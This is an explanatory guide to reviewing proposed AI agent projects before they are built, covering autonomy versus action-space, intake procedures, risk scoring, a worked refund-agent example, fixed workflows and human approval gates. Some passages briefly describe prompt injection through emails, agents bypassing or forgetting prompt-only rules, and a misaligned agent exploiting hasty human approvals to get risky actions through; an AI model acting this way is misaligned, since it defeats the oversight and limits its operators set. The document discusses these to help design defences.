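# Reviewing an AI agent project before it is built: autonomy, side effects, trust boundaries and tests

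## The decisions to make before building an agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses its own steps towards a goal and uses other software to carry them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork. Agents can also send emails, spend money and delete files, so some organisations hold an intake review of each proposed agent before anyone builds it. The reviewers decide whether the task needs an agent, how much the agent may do unsupervised, which changes it may make, which inputs it may trust and what tests it must pass before a pilot (a first limited use with real users, data or systems).

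### How an agent works

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on a meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that even leading AI companies emphasize different things. OpenAI emphasizes the work a system does independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process. Anthropic's wording is more useful to a reviewer, who can check it against a design. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) offers a shorter definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

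A tool is a function that the model can call to read from another system or act on it. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a website's checkout page has stopped working. The model receives the request, standing instructions and a description of each tool. It then outputs a tool call, such as one to open the error log. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then calls a tool to open the file mentioned in the log, and the process repeats. The loop stops when the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

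The growing transcript serves as short-term memory. For longer-term memory, Willison suggests giving the agent more tools to save notes and fetch them later. The model can only request tool calls, so nothing outside the conversation changes until the harness runs a tool. Before that happens, ordinary code can reject the request, record it or hold it for a person to review.

In a fixed workflow, by contrast, code sets the order of steps and a model only fills in some of them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, makes this distinction and describes five common workflow patterns. For example, a support desk might have a model label each incoming email as a refund request, a general question or a technical fault, and code then sends the email down one of three set paths. A mislabelled email still goes down one of those three paths. The World Economic Forum's *AI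 Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, suggests that an agent probably fits if people can state the goal and the constraints but not the steps, and that they need automation if they can script every step.

The loop is also vulnerable because the model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and can confuse them. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model mistakes for an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that causes a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware. Reviewers therefore mark trust boundaries, the lines where a system must check data or requests because one side deserves less trust than the other.

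### Action-space and autonomy

People often call an agent "powerful" or "autonomous" as if the words meant the same. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, separates two properties in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. Action-space is the set of actions an agent can take, and its tools and their permissions fix it. Autonomy is how far the agent decides what to do without a person's involvement. It depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and on where people step in. Version 1.5 of the framework, published in May 2026 and updated in June, illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent:

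| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one; cannot write files or go online | Browses the web and changes files, but a person approves each step or the agent follows a set procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features on its own |

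The bottom-left and top-right cells show why a review needs to cover both autonomy and tools. A reviewer who asked only about autonomy would worry more about the agent that reads files freely than about the one that edits them under supervision, even though the first agent cannot change any files. Someone who asked only about tools would overlook the person who checks each of the editing agent's changes before it is made.

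The two properties also need different remedies. A team can shrink an action-space by removing a tool, making it read-only, or confining it to a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot affect other systems. This is hard with some agents, such as computer use agents, which click and type in a browser and on a desktop and so can do nearly anything a person could do at that screen. A team can reduce autonomy by writing a stricter procedure or adding human involvement. IMDA describes four degrees of involvement, from approval of every action to an audit afterwards. Most business systems mix fixed rules with some freedom. The guidance is still changing, and CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government was strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous agents.

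### Who proposes, who reviews and what they write down

A proposal usually comes from the part of the business that wants the agent. Under agent-intake's *Maker guide*, a published intake procedure for US financial firms, the would-be builder first finds a sponsor, normally a manager, who will answer for the agent. Nobody can sponsor their own request. The form then puts six questions:

- Will the agent move money?
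- Will it deal with customers or other outsiders?
- Can it act without a human checkpoint or routine monitoring?
- Will it handle customers' private data?
- Will it handle confidential information that could move markets?
- Will data cross national or regional borders?

"Not sure" counts as yes.

These answers and the intended audience set the depth of the review. A personal research assistant that reads only its owner's notes needs only the sponsor's approval. An agent for a whole team normally goes to information security, privacy and compliance, and two of the three must agree. An agent that moves money or talks to customers gets the fullest review, in which lawyers and model-risk specialists join the panel and three of the five must agree. Panels can approve, approve with conditions or deny, and a denied applicant can appeal with new facts. If the sponsor of a personal agent never responds,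 the request closes as denied, by default on day 11.

The World Economic Forum proposes a more detailed project document, a profile in seven sections. The first three state what the agent is for, where it will work (its users, systems, classes of data and jurisdictions) and what it may do freely, may do under certain conditions or may never do. Two more cover how software will enforce those limits and what evidence the agent needs before release or before it gains more freedom. The last two cover monitoring, including a log of incidents and changes, and sign-off, including a schedule for the next review. The section on what the agent may do includes a register of consequential events, such as actions with serious legal, financial or safety effects. Each entry lists the action, why it matters, whether it can be reversed, the checkpoint before it, who approves it and how to escalate it.

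Several groups write this profile together. Developers describe what the system can do and where it fails. The unit that will use the agent defines its role and the limits of its authority. Risk and compliance staff then review the draft, and inadequate drafts go back for revision. Both the deployment owner and a named risk owner must approve the profile before implementation. Approval covers one workflow, so using the same agent for another requires a new profile. Some projects need less documentation, and Microsoft's *Agent design canvas overview* describes a lightweight version in which a team sets out what the agent must do, know and control.

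Some large firms already divide the work similarly. At the accountancy firm PwC in Singapore, a use case owner confirms that a report-drafting agent serves a real need and stays accountable for its use, while a technology risk team advises on controls and a separate team builds the agent. The drug company MSD fast-tracks agents with little autonomy and refers those with the most to an enterprise architecture review. IMDA published both accounts as case studies, but neither includes figures on harm avoided or good projects rejected. The World Economic Forum calls its own profile an early contribution that will need revision. For now, the main argument for intake review is that it resembles older practice in software security.

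That practice combines security design review, in which specialists examine a planned system while it is still easy to change, with threat modelling, in which they write out step by step how an attacker might break it. For agents, IMDA recommends threat modelling along with taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through every part of the system it can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle agents within their existing security programmes, and one of their scenarios shows why tracing matters. An agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation connects a scheduling component from another company, gives it broad access and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over that component can call sensitive account functions and then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds,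 which a review of the ticket agent alone would miss.

Under agent-intake, a team must also return for review after approval if it shares the agent more widely than it declared, connects new data or moves the agent to an environment with different permissions. IMDA suggests another review after technical changes such as a new model, changes in the business setting, signs of worse performance or new legal requirements. It would match the depth of the review to the change, with a light check for a reworded prompt and a full governance review for a new model or a change in autonomy.

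### What raises the impact and what raises the likelihood

Reviewers need a way to compare proposals. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable the harm is).

Five factors affect the impact of an agent's failure. The first is the setting, since a wrong payment does more harm than a poor meeting summary, and an agent that supports many business processes does more damage when it fails. The second is access to sensitive data, especially if long-term memory carries the data from one session to the next. The third is access to outside systems, because the agent could leak data to them or overwhelm them with requests. The fourth is the scope of the agent's actions, meaning whether it can write as well as read and how many different things it can do. The fifth is whether its actions can be reversed.

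The likelihood of a failure depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to outside systems, its reliance on a supplier's product that the organisation cannot fully inspect, and the complexity of the whole system, which grows when several agents hand work to one another. Outside systems affect likelihood through what the agent receives from them, such as a web page with injected text, and they also affect how much harm the agent can do through what it sends out.

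Reversibility belongs under impact because being able to undo an action changes how much harm an error does, not how often errors happen. For example, two agents might each get one action in a hundred wrong. If one books meetings, a person can move a bad booking in seconds. If the other emails suppliers, nobody can recall the message, and the company may owe money if the message placed an order. Autonomy, by contrast, affects the error rate. An agent that follows a set procedure makes few choices, while one that plans every step makes many and is harder to predict. With more freedom, the booking agent would make bad bookings more often, but each would be just as easy to move.

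The division is not strict. Autonomy can raise the total harm as well as its probability, because an unwatched agent could repeat one mistake several hundred times. IMDA also warns that agents can act too fast for oversight to stop them in time. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the error while there is still time to undo it. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, took some of this into account when it built an agent for its own IT tickets. It scored every type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step, and set the agent's autonomy accordingly.

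### A refund agent under review

A retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day. They average $40 and never exceed $500, so about $40,000 a day is at stake. The retailer's support team proposes an agent that would read customers' emails, look up their orders, issue refunds and reply.

The agent would have two kinds of side effect, meaning changes outside its working memory. A refund moves money out of the company and alters the payment and order records. A reply goes to an outsider and may reveal someone else's data or promise something the retailer then has to honour. IMDA lists payments and sent communications as examples of irreversible actions. Reading emails and looking up orders change nothing, but they are still risky because anyone can write to the agent, and personal data from the order system could end up in a reply.

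If the agent wrongly granted 2% of requests at the average value, the retailer would lose $800 a day, or roughly $290,000 a year. If someone found wording that fooled the model and it was used in every request, at $500 each, the retailer would lose $500,000 in one day. The loss could be even higher, because $500 is only the most that customers have requested so far. If the refund tool accepts any amount, the agent's action-space includes refunds of any size.

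Published advice differs on whether agents should do this work. Anthropic names customer support, including refunds, as one of the two most promising uses for agents, partly because a company can measure whether the agent resolved the customer's problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would restrict agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A single $40 refund probably fits that description, but a thousand a day may not, because the same flaw could affect all of them. Under the agent-intake rules, the proposal would go to the fullest review because the agent moves money and deals with customers, either of which is enough to require it.

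The reviewers would need answers to at least these questions, several of which adapt the checks for design reviews and launches in agent-axiom's *Cheat Sheets*:

- Does the job need an agent, or could code apply the refund policy to most requests?
- Which refunds may go out without a person's approval, and up to what amount?
- Does the refund tool itself confirm that the order exists, belongs to the sender and has not already had a refund? If a payment times out and the agent tries again, does the customer get paid twice?
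- What can the text of an email influence, and what must it never influence?
- How much personal data does an order lookup return, and what stops that data from appearing in a reply?
- Which named person owns the agent, and can that person switch off refunds while replies continue?
- What must the agent pass before a pilot? IMDA released a starter kit for such tests in October 2026, as Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*.
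- Which later changes, such as a higher refund limit or a new model, send the project back to review?

There are four broad approaches to these questions, and many organisations combine them. One is to build a fixed workflow first and use an agent only where the workflow falls short. Another is to use an agent but have people approve its consequential actions, such as large refunds. A third, which comes from security, is to assume that some email will eventually deceive the model, and to build limits into the surrounding software that hold even then. The fourth is to give the agent an autonomy budget, an enforced allowance of actions, money, time or risk, and to raise it as evidence of good performance builds up.

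## The case for a fixed workflow first

Supporters of this approach start with the simplest design that could do the job and give the model more freedom only when that design falls short. The current form of this advice dates to Anthropic's December 2024 guide, which drew on work with dozens of teams.

### The ladder from one model call to an agent

The guide orders designs by complexity. The simplest is a single call to a model, with a few worked examples and with retrieval, meaning software that finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Anthropic thought this was usually enough. The next is a workflow of several calls. The most complex is an agent, which suits open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. More complex designs are often slower and more expensive, so a team should use one only when tests show better results.

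Anthropic found five workflow patterns in use:

| Pattern | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each call works on the previous call's output, and code can check the result in between | Write an outline, check it against set criteria, then write the document |
| Routing | A classifier sorts each input and code sends it to a specialised next step | Send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model |
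| Parallelization | Several calls run at once, on separate parts of a task or on the same task so that code can count votes | Have several prompts look for security flaws in the same code |
| Orchestrator-workers | One model divides up the task and hands the parts to other calls | Change many files in a program |
| Evaluator-optimizer | One call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats | Refine a literary translation |

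Orchestrator-workers is barely a fixed workflow, because a model chooses the subtasks. Evaluator-optimizer is fixed only if code caps the number of cycles.

Anthropic has since changed its advice on where to start. Its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026) covers three patterns (sequential, parallel and evaluator-optimizer) and treats a workflow as a structure around agents, which still make decisions within their own steps. It tells developers to try a single agent for the whole job first, with the steps written into the prompt, and to split the job up only if that proves unreliable. Anthropic's undated white paper *Building Effective AI Agents* lists "processing returns" as a job for a single agent. For work that needs tight control, such as financial transactions, it recommends either a single agent or a sequential workflow, because auditors can follow one agent more easily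 than several working together. This reasoning doesn't support choosing an agent over code. In October 2026 Anthropic also advised developers that using fewer subagents, the helpers to which a main agent delegates work, can improve quality and cut costs.

Anthropic still prefers simple designs, but it now counts a single agent as simple. Microsoft has stayed closer to the 2024 advice. In the documentation for its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents and workflows, it tells developers, "If you can write a function to handle the task, do that". A function here means ordinary code. In an earlier version of the page, Microsoft explained that agents are a poor fit for highly structured tasks because they can add needless uncertainty, delay and cost, and noted that AI can help write the function.

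### Testing, tracing and cost

The support desk's email-sorting workflow has only three paths, and testers can send hundreds of emails down each one. An agent that calls one of five tools in each of ten rounds could follow 5¹⁰ different sequences, or nearly ten million, not counting differences in the inputs to each call. Most would never occur, but testers cannot be sure in advance which ones will.

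A fixed order also makes faults easier to trace. According to Anthropic's white paper, a team can map the whole process of a sequential workflow, estimate its cost and find a fault by examining one stage at a time. An agent's path can change from run to run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, and that its logs can grow too long and repetitive to be useful. A model's output can vary inside a workflow too, but code limits which later steps that variation can affect.

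The software engineer Sean Goedecke prefers agents for most hard problems, but in *Build agents, not pipelines* he concedes that their cost is hard to predict. An agent might need a few rounds or hundreds to finish a job, at a cost of a few cents or many dollars. A subtle change in users' data could double the time and cost of every task. Developers have tighter control over a single model call because they can set how much the model reasons, and Goedecke thinks this limits overruns to perhaps 10% or 20%.

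*Building an internal agent* describes a small case at the company Imprint, where engineers posted proposed code changes in a chat channel to ask for reviews. A model with access to the chat and the code repository had to mark the changes that were already merged (added to the main code). It worked well, but it sometimes marked changes that were still waiting, and then nobody looked at them. The company switched to a script to control the process, which other engineers could review like any other code. Software could look up exactly whether a change had been merged, so the model's flexibility had no benefit and caused occasional mistakes.

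### How errors multiply

Anthropic's 2024 guide also mentioned that errors can compound. In the simplest model, a run has N steps, each succeeds independently with the same probability p, and all must succeed, so the chance of a faultless run is pᴺ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 95% per step, it would complete 20 steps without error only about 36% of the time. To complete 50 steps without error 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

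Real runs do not follow this formula closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline, because steps depend on one another and agents can recover from mistakes. Dependence can make the true success rate higher or lower than the formula predicts. If mistakes cluster in a few difficult cases, for example, most runs will contain none, and more will succeed than predicted.

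Within a run, however, one mistake often leads to others. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that leaves a filter out of a database query, saves the resulting table and relies on it in every later step. The final answer can be consistent with the table and still be wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models also make more errors when their context contains their earlier errors. It estimates from a manual analysis of failed runs that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, three tests of agents. The paper acknowledges that judging individual steps on these tests is subjective.

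*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an older coding agent, SWE-agent running GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may reflect harder tasks, on which both first and later edits are more likely to fail.

The formula also counts a run as failed after any error, even one that the agent later corrects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows how much this matters with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never corrects anything, the chance that the run is clean after 50 steps is about 22% (0.97⁵⁰). With the same error rate but a 50% chance of correcting a contaminated run at each step, the figure rises to about 84%.

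A reviewer needs to know how the agent would discover its mistakes. Small models often miss theirs. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of tasks that require many rounds of tool use. Runs contained errors 79% of the time on one set and 96% on the other, and the model later corrected only about 19% of its wrong steps. Stronger models with reliable checks can keep going much longer. In November 2026 Anthropic described how a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, work in which software can check every step. A wrongly approved refund produces no error message, since the payment goes through and the customer has no reason to complain.

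Splitting up a task can reduce the error rate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a million-step run without a mistake, using a method that broke the task into the smallest possible pieces so that a model handled one step at a time. This is good evidence for fixed steps when a task can be divided that finely, but many tasks can't be.

### Which tasks suit an agent

In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, advise organisations to restrict agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider alternatives even for some of those. For repetitive work, these include cutting back a low-value process or dropping it. For example, a company that wants an agent to compile a weekly report might find that nobody reads the report and stop producing it.

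Where an organisation uses an agent, the agencies recommend explicit control flows, which limit how far the agent's planning can depart from authorised actions. They also recommend starting with clearly defined tasks and expanding gradually. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains.

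If organisations followed this advice literally, they would have few uses for agents. The guidance says agents can automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks, but ordinary code usually handles those best. That would leave agents mainly with low-risk work that is hard to script, such as research in public sources. The agencies support their advice with hypothetical scenarios, including one about a procurement agent, not with figures on how often agents cause harm. Their caution is reasonable for a government department or a power company, where one failure could do serious damage, but a retailer that can afford a few bad refunds might accept more risk.

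### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a stronger claim. They rank systems on five levels according to how much a model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that people have written.
3. The model chooses a tool and what to put into it.
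4. The model decides which step comes next and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Only the last level counts as fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. On the first four levels, developers decide what code the system can reach, so they can, for example, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code could act in ways nobody foresaw, including bypassing its safeguards. Individually safe actions could also cause harm in combination. Some benefits grow with autonomy too, especially assistance and efficiency, but they found no clear benefit from full autonomy.

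They compare the danger with a false alarm in 1980, when US computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

The main objection to a ban on full autonomy comes from people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Its supporters hope AGI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and some writers expect it to be fully autonomous. If they are right, the ban would also rule out those benefits. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI too, if anyone builds it.

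The paper defines full autonomy in two ways. In its table, any system that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include the coding agents that many companies already use. Elsewhere, full autonomy means writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent that cannot leave its sandbox. The narrower definition is easier to defend, but it makes the paper an argument for firm constraints more than one against agents. The evidence is a survey of what people have written about agents, with no measurements of harm at each level. The proposed refund agent would be at level 4, so the ban would not cover it. The broader claim that risk grows as an agent is given more control would still favour the lowest level that can do the job.

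### Whether better models make fixed steps obsolete

Goedecke believes that Anthropic's 2024 advice is already partly out of date. An agent leaves more decisions to the model, so it gains more when a better model comes out, while a workflow still makes the new model follow the old plan. A workflow also has to supply all the information the model will need up front, and working out which information matters can be as hard as solving the problem. An agent can look for more information when it needs it. Goedecke knows of several projects that moved from workflows to agents and none that moved the other way.

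Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish work too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in. Engineers added resets to the software to clear this text. The problem disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight".

Those resets made up for a weakness in one model, whereas a rule that customers have 30 days to return goods is the retailer's decision and stays correct whichever model the retailer uses. *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*, by the same Imprint engineer, describes an agent with a similar rule, which was to alert colleagues only to critical security flaws in the company's software. After an upgrade from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, the agent became good at working out who should fix each flaw, which takes judgement, but it kept reporting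 less serious flaws however firmly the prompt told it not to. The engineer moved the severity filter into code, left the search for the right person to the model, and reports that the new version works every time. Newer models may follow such a rule more reliably, but a filter in code takes almost no computing power to run.

The engineer's move from an agent to a workflow also shows that Goedecke's observation does not hold everywhere. Salesforce, which sells an agent product called Agentforce, may be another exception. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* describes a shift towards rule-based automation and quotes an executive who said the company had had more confidence in language models a year earlier. Salesforce considers that account an oversimplification, according to Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*

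Rewriting an agent as code has also become quick. The Imprint engineer gives a coding model the agent's prompt and some recent logs and gets a working replacement in a few minutes, so a team loses little if a later model makes some of its coded steps unnecessary. The engineer still builds the first version as an agent, to learn where the difficulties are, and then moves control into code. A team can do this and still follow the workflow-first approach, as long as the agent stays a prototype and the pilot uses the workflow.

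### The refund agent as a workflow

A reviewer who took this approach would reject the refund agent as proposed and approve a workflow in its place. The model would have no tools. It would read each email and return an order number and a reason from a fixed list, such as "damaged" or "never arrived". Code would do the rest:

1. Check the format of the model's answer, and send the email to a member of staff if the format is wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* treats a badly formatted answer as a possible sign of faulty reasoning, so the code should not try to repair it.
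2. Look up the order and confirm that it belongs to the sender and has not already had a refund.
3. Apply the refund policy, including the time limit.
4. Pay the amount in the order record and send a standard reply, or pass the case to staff.

Suppose the model gets the order number and the reason right 99% of the time each, and the errors are independent. About 2% of emails would then produce at least one error. The loss should be much smaller than the $800 a day from an agent that wrongly granted 2% of requests, because most wrong order numbers would fail the ownership check.

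An email with hidden instructions could change only the order number and the reason. A customer might use the instructions to make the model answer "damaged", but could get the same result by claiming that the goods arrived damaged. The retailer would still need a defence against false claims, such as asking for a photograph.

Goedecke argues that workflows are no safer than agents, because developers can put the same checks inside an agent's tools. That is true of the payment, since a refund tool that checked the order and fixed the amount would protect the money equally well. But the workflow's reply is safer, because standard wording rules out the leaks and promises that an agent's own wording might contain. Customers may find the standard wording impersonal.

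The retailer might not need a model. Customers could pick the order and the reason on a web form, and a model, if one were used, would handle only the emails that still came in. Staff would deal with cases the rules did not cover, such as a message about two orders or a request for an exchange. If several hundred of these arrived each day, the support team could propose an agent for them and would have a record of real cases to test it on.

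## The case for human approval of consequential actions

A company can let an agent choose its own steps but use approval gates, where the agent waits for a person's consent, for the few that could do serious harm. IMDA recommends gates before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, an Australian government standard, also calls for set decision points and approvals. A gate before every action would leave people with almost as much work as before, and IMDA accepts that constant oversight is impractical at scale. The company therefore needs to decide, before the agent is built, which actions need a gate.

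### From side effects to tiers

The team first lists every side effect the agent could have, one tool at a time. One tool can allow several actions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that lets an agent both read proposed changes and submit new code. The list should also include knock-on effects. If another program emails the customer whenever an order's status changes, an agent that can edit the status can trigger an email.

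Reading is usually harmless, but a web search sends the search terms to another company, and they may include a customer's name. Repeated or badly written queries can also slow a database down for everyone. Writing inside the company's own systems carries more risk, but colleagues can often correct a wrong entry before it matters. Effects outside the company are the hardest to correct because someone else has to cooperate.

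The team then scores each side effect as Dayos scored its IT tickets, on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of oversight. Reversibility needs the most care, because software can undo an action while its effects remain:

| Action | Technical undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change a shared file | Restore the earlier version | Decisions that colleagues based on the wrong version |
| Send an email | Delete the sender's copy or send a correction | The recipient has read it and may have acted on it |
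| Accept a supplier's contract | Cancel the order in the purchasing system | A possible duty to pay |
| Give someone access to records | Withdraw the access | Anything that person has copied |

A reviewer should score an action by the effects that would remain after undoing it. Whether a person can oversee an agent's actions depends on how many there are, how quickly they must happen and whether the person has the expertise to judge them. One person can check 20 contracts a day but not 20,000 price changes. IMDA warns that people who get an agent to write software may not know enough to review the code.

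The scores place each action in a tier, which determines whether the agent decides alone, the agent needs a person's approval, or a person decides alone. Dayos's account gives no formula for combining the scores. A cautious rule is to base the tier on the worst score, because an average could put an action in a low tier for being easy to review even if a mistake would be ruinous. Difficulty of oversight should never be a reason to give an agent more autonomy. If an action is severe, hard to undo and too frequent to review, the team should refuse or redesign it. For example, an agent could prepare a night's price changes for a manager to release as one batch after checking a summary.

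None of the three scores covers how likely a mistake is, which suits an intake review because nobody can measure the error rate of an agent that has not been built.

The team also has to design the approval steps. Besides high-stakes and irreversible actions, IMDA suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for anything above a limit the user has set. Approval requests should be short and state the risk. Approvers may need to edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and for high-risk actions the company can require a written reason. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action.

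Code should enforce the approval requirement. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval for a system command can be permanent for a project, although the software asks again if a later command looks suspicious. Lasting approvals spare the user many interruptions, but they can let later actions go ahead without a new human check.

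### Five levels of autonomy

Tiers set who decides on a single action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale for the agent as a whole. It defines autonomy much as IMDA does and argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities. For example, a very capable agent that consults its user before every step has little autonomy.

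Their example uses the same model, tools and request at every level. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports while the user plans and does the research | The agent acts only when the user asks or agrees |
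| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the work with the user | The user can edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice | The user can pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | The user chooses in advance which actions need approval |
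| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | The user can read logs and press an emergency off-switch |

An agent that acts freely except at approval gates is at level 4. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and they recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work in which mistakes can do great harm. On that view, approval is too weak a safeguard for the most serious actions, and a person should carry them out, with at most some help from the agent.

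They also raise three problems with level 4. Users may approve requests without thinking. A misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its users' aims, could exploit this to get risky actions approved. And an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential. A side-effect list helps with the last problem, because people classify the actions in advance and code applies the classification.

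The scale fits some business agents poorly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. For a personal assistant, the user is a sensible approver. In a refund department, however, the customer makes the request and has an incentive to approve it, so the reviewer of such an agent has to name an approver who answers to the company.

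Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. An outside body would then run private tests before issuing the certificate. That body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluator METR, or a company. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it, perhaps through a faster process if the change was small.

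To find an agent's level, testers would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it reached a chosen pass mark, it would count as level 5. Otherwise they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it passed. This procedure partly measures competence, which the framework is supposed to keep separate from autonomy. Two agents with the same approval rules could receive different levels because one needed more help to reach the pass mark.

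A certificate would also be little help in judging how carefully people use their power to refuse. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies' safety policies, some of which treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. They argue that an agent that could earn the same money after one simple approval would be about as risky.

### How three companies assign authority

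IMDA's framework includes case studies from Dayos, MSD and OCBC. These are the companies' own accounts, and none of them gives an error rate.

Dayos sells Hero, a platform for agents that work inside business software, and used it to replace its own IT ticketing system. The change took 45 days and cut annual licence costs by $121,000. About 60% of tickets are in the lowest tier, which covers password resets, access requests and status questions. The agent proposes a solution, and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample of these cases biweekly. Another 30% are moderately severe and only partly reversible, such as failed connections between systems. For these the agent reads the logs, identifies a probable cause and writes up a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%,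 which include security changes, permission changes and releases of software to live systems. Dayos may reconsider some of these when safeguards improve.

Dayos describes every action in the lowest tier as reversible, which is doubtful for password resets and access requests. An impostor who asked for a reset would also confirm it, and could copy confidential files before the next audit. Dayos may check identities in ways it does not describe. Even so, a company that copies these tiers should look closely at any request that gives someone access.

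MSD, the drug company, assigns each agent as a whole to one of five levels of agency, based on factors such as its permissions, its access to data and the amount of human oversight. Agents with little autonomy go through a fast track, those with the most go through an architecture review, and those in between go through MSD's existing AI impact assessment. MSD does not consider monitoring enough for the highest levels. It is building software that checks agents' actions against company policy as they run, and intends to have it in place before allowing more autonomy. MSD also confines agents from outside suppliers to the suppliers' own products by default, because the suppliers may not have fully tested them on actions that cross into other systems.

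A company can grade a whole agent to decide how thoroughly to review it, or grade each action to decide which ones need human approval. It could use both, since an agent with a high overall grade may still have many harmless actions.

OCBC, a Singapore bank, does not let its AI system make decisions. OCBC's private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, has to document how clients became wealthy. The system reads tax filings, company reports and property records, then drafts a memo following the bank's guidelines. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and runs only when a set workflow starts it. People check the results after document analysis and again at the end.

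A side-effect list for this system would be nearly empty, but the system could still do harm. If the draft left out a suspicious source of income and the person checking it did not notice, the bank might accept a client it should have refused. Reviewers of an agent that only gives advice therefore need to consider the decisions people will base on that advice.

### High-risk capabilities

Some capabilities need extra scrutiny in almost any agent. Khoo and colleagues present a method for finding them, the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. They define capabilities as the actions a system can carry out by itself with its tools. GovTech's *Introducing the ARC Framework* explains that a capability needs both an action and the means to perform it, so an agent with a terminal but no permission to run commands cannot run code. GovTech's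 *For AI Developers* adds that if one agent in a system has a capability, the whole system has it.

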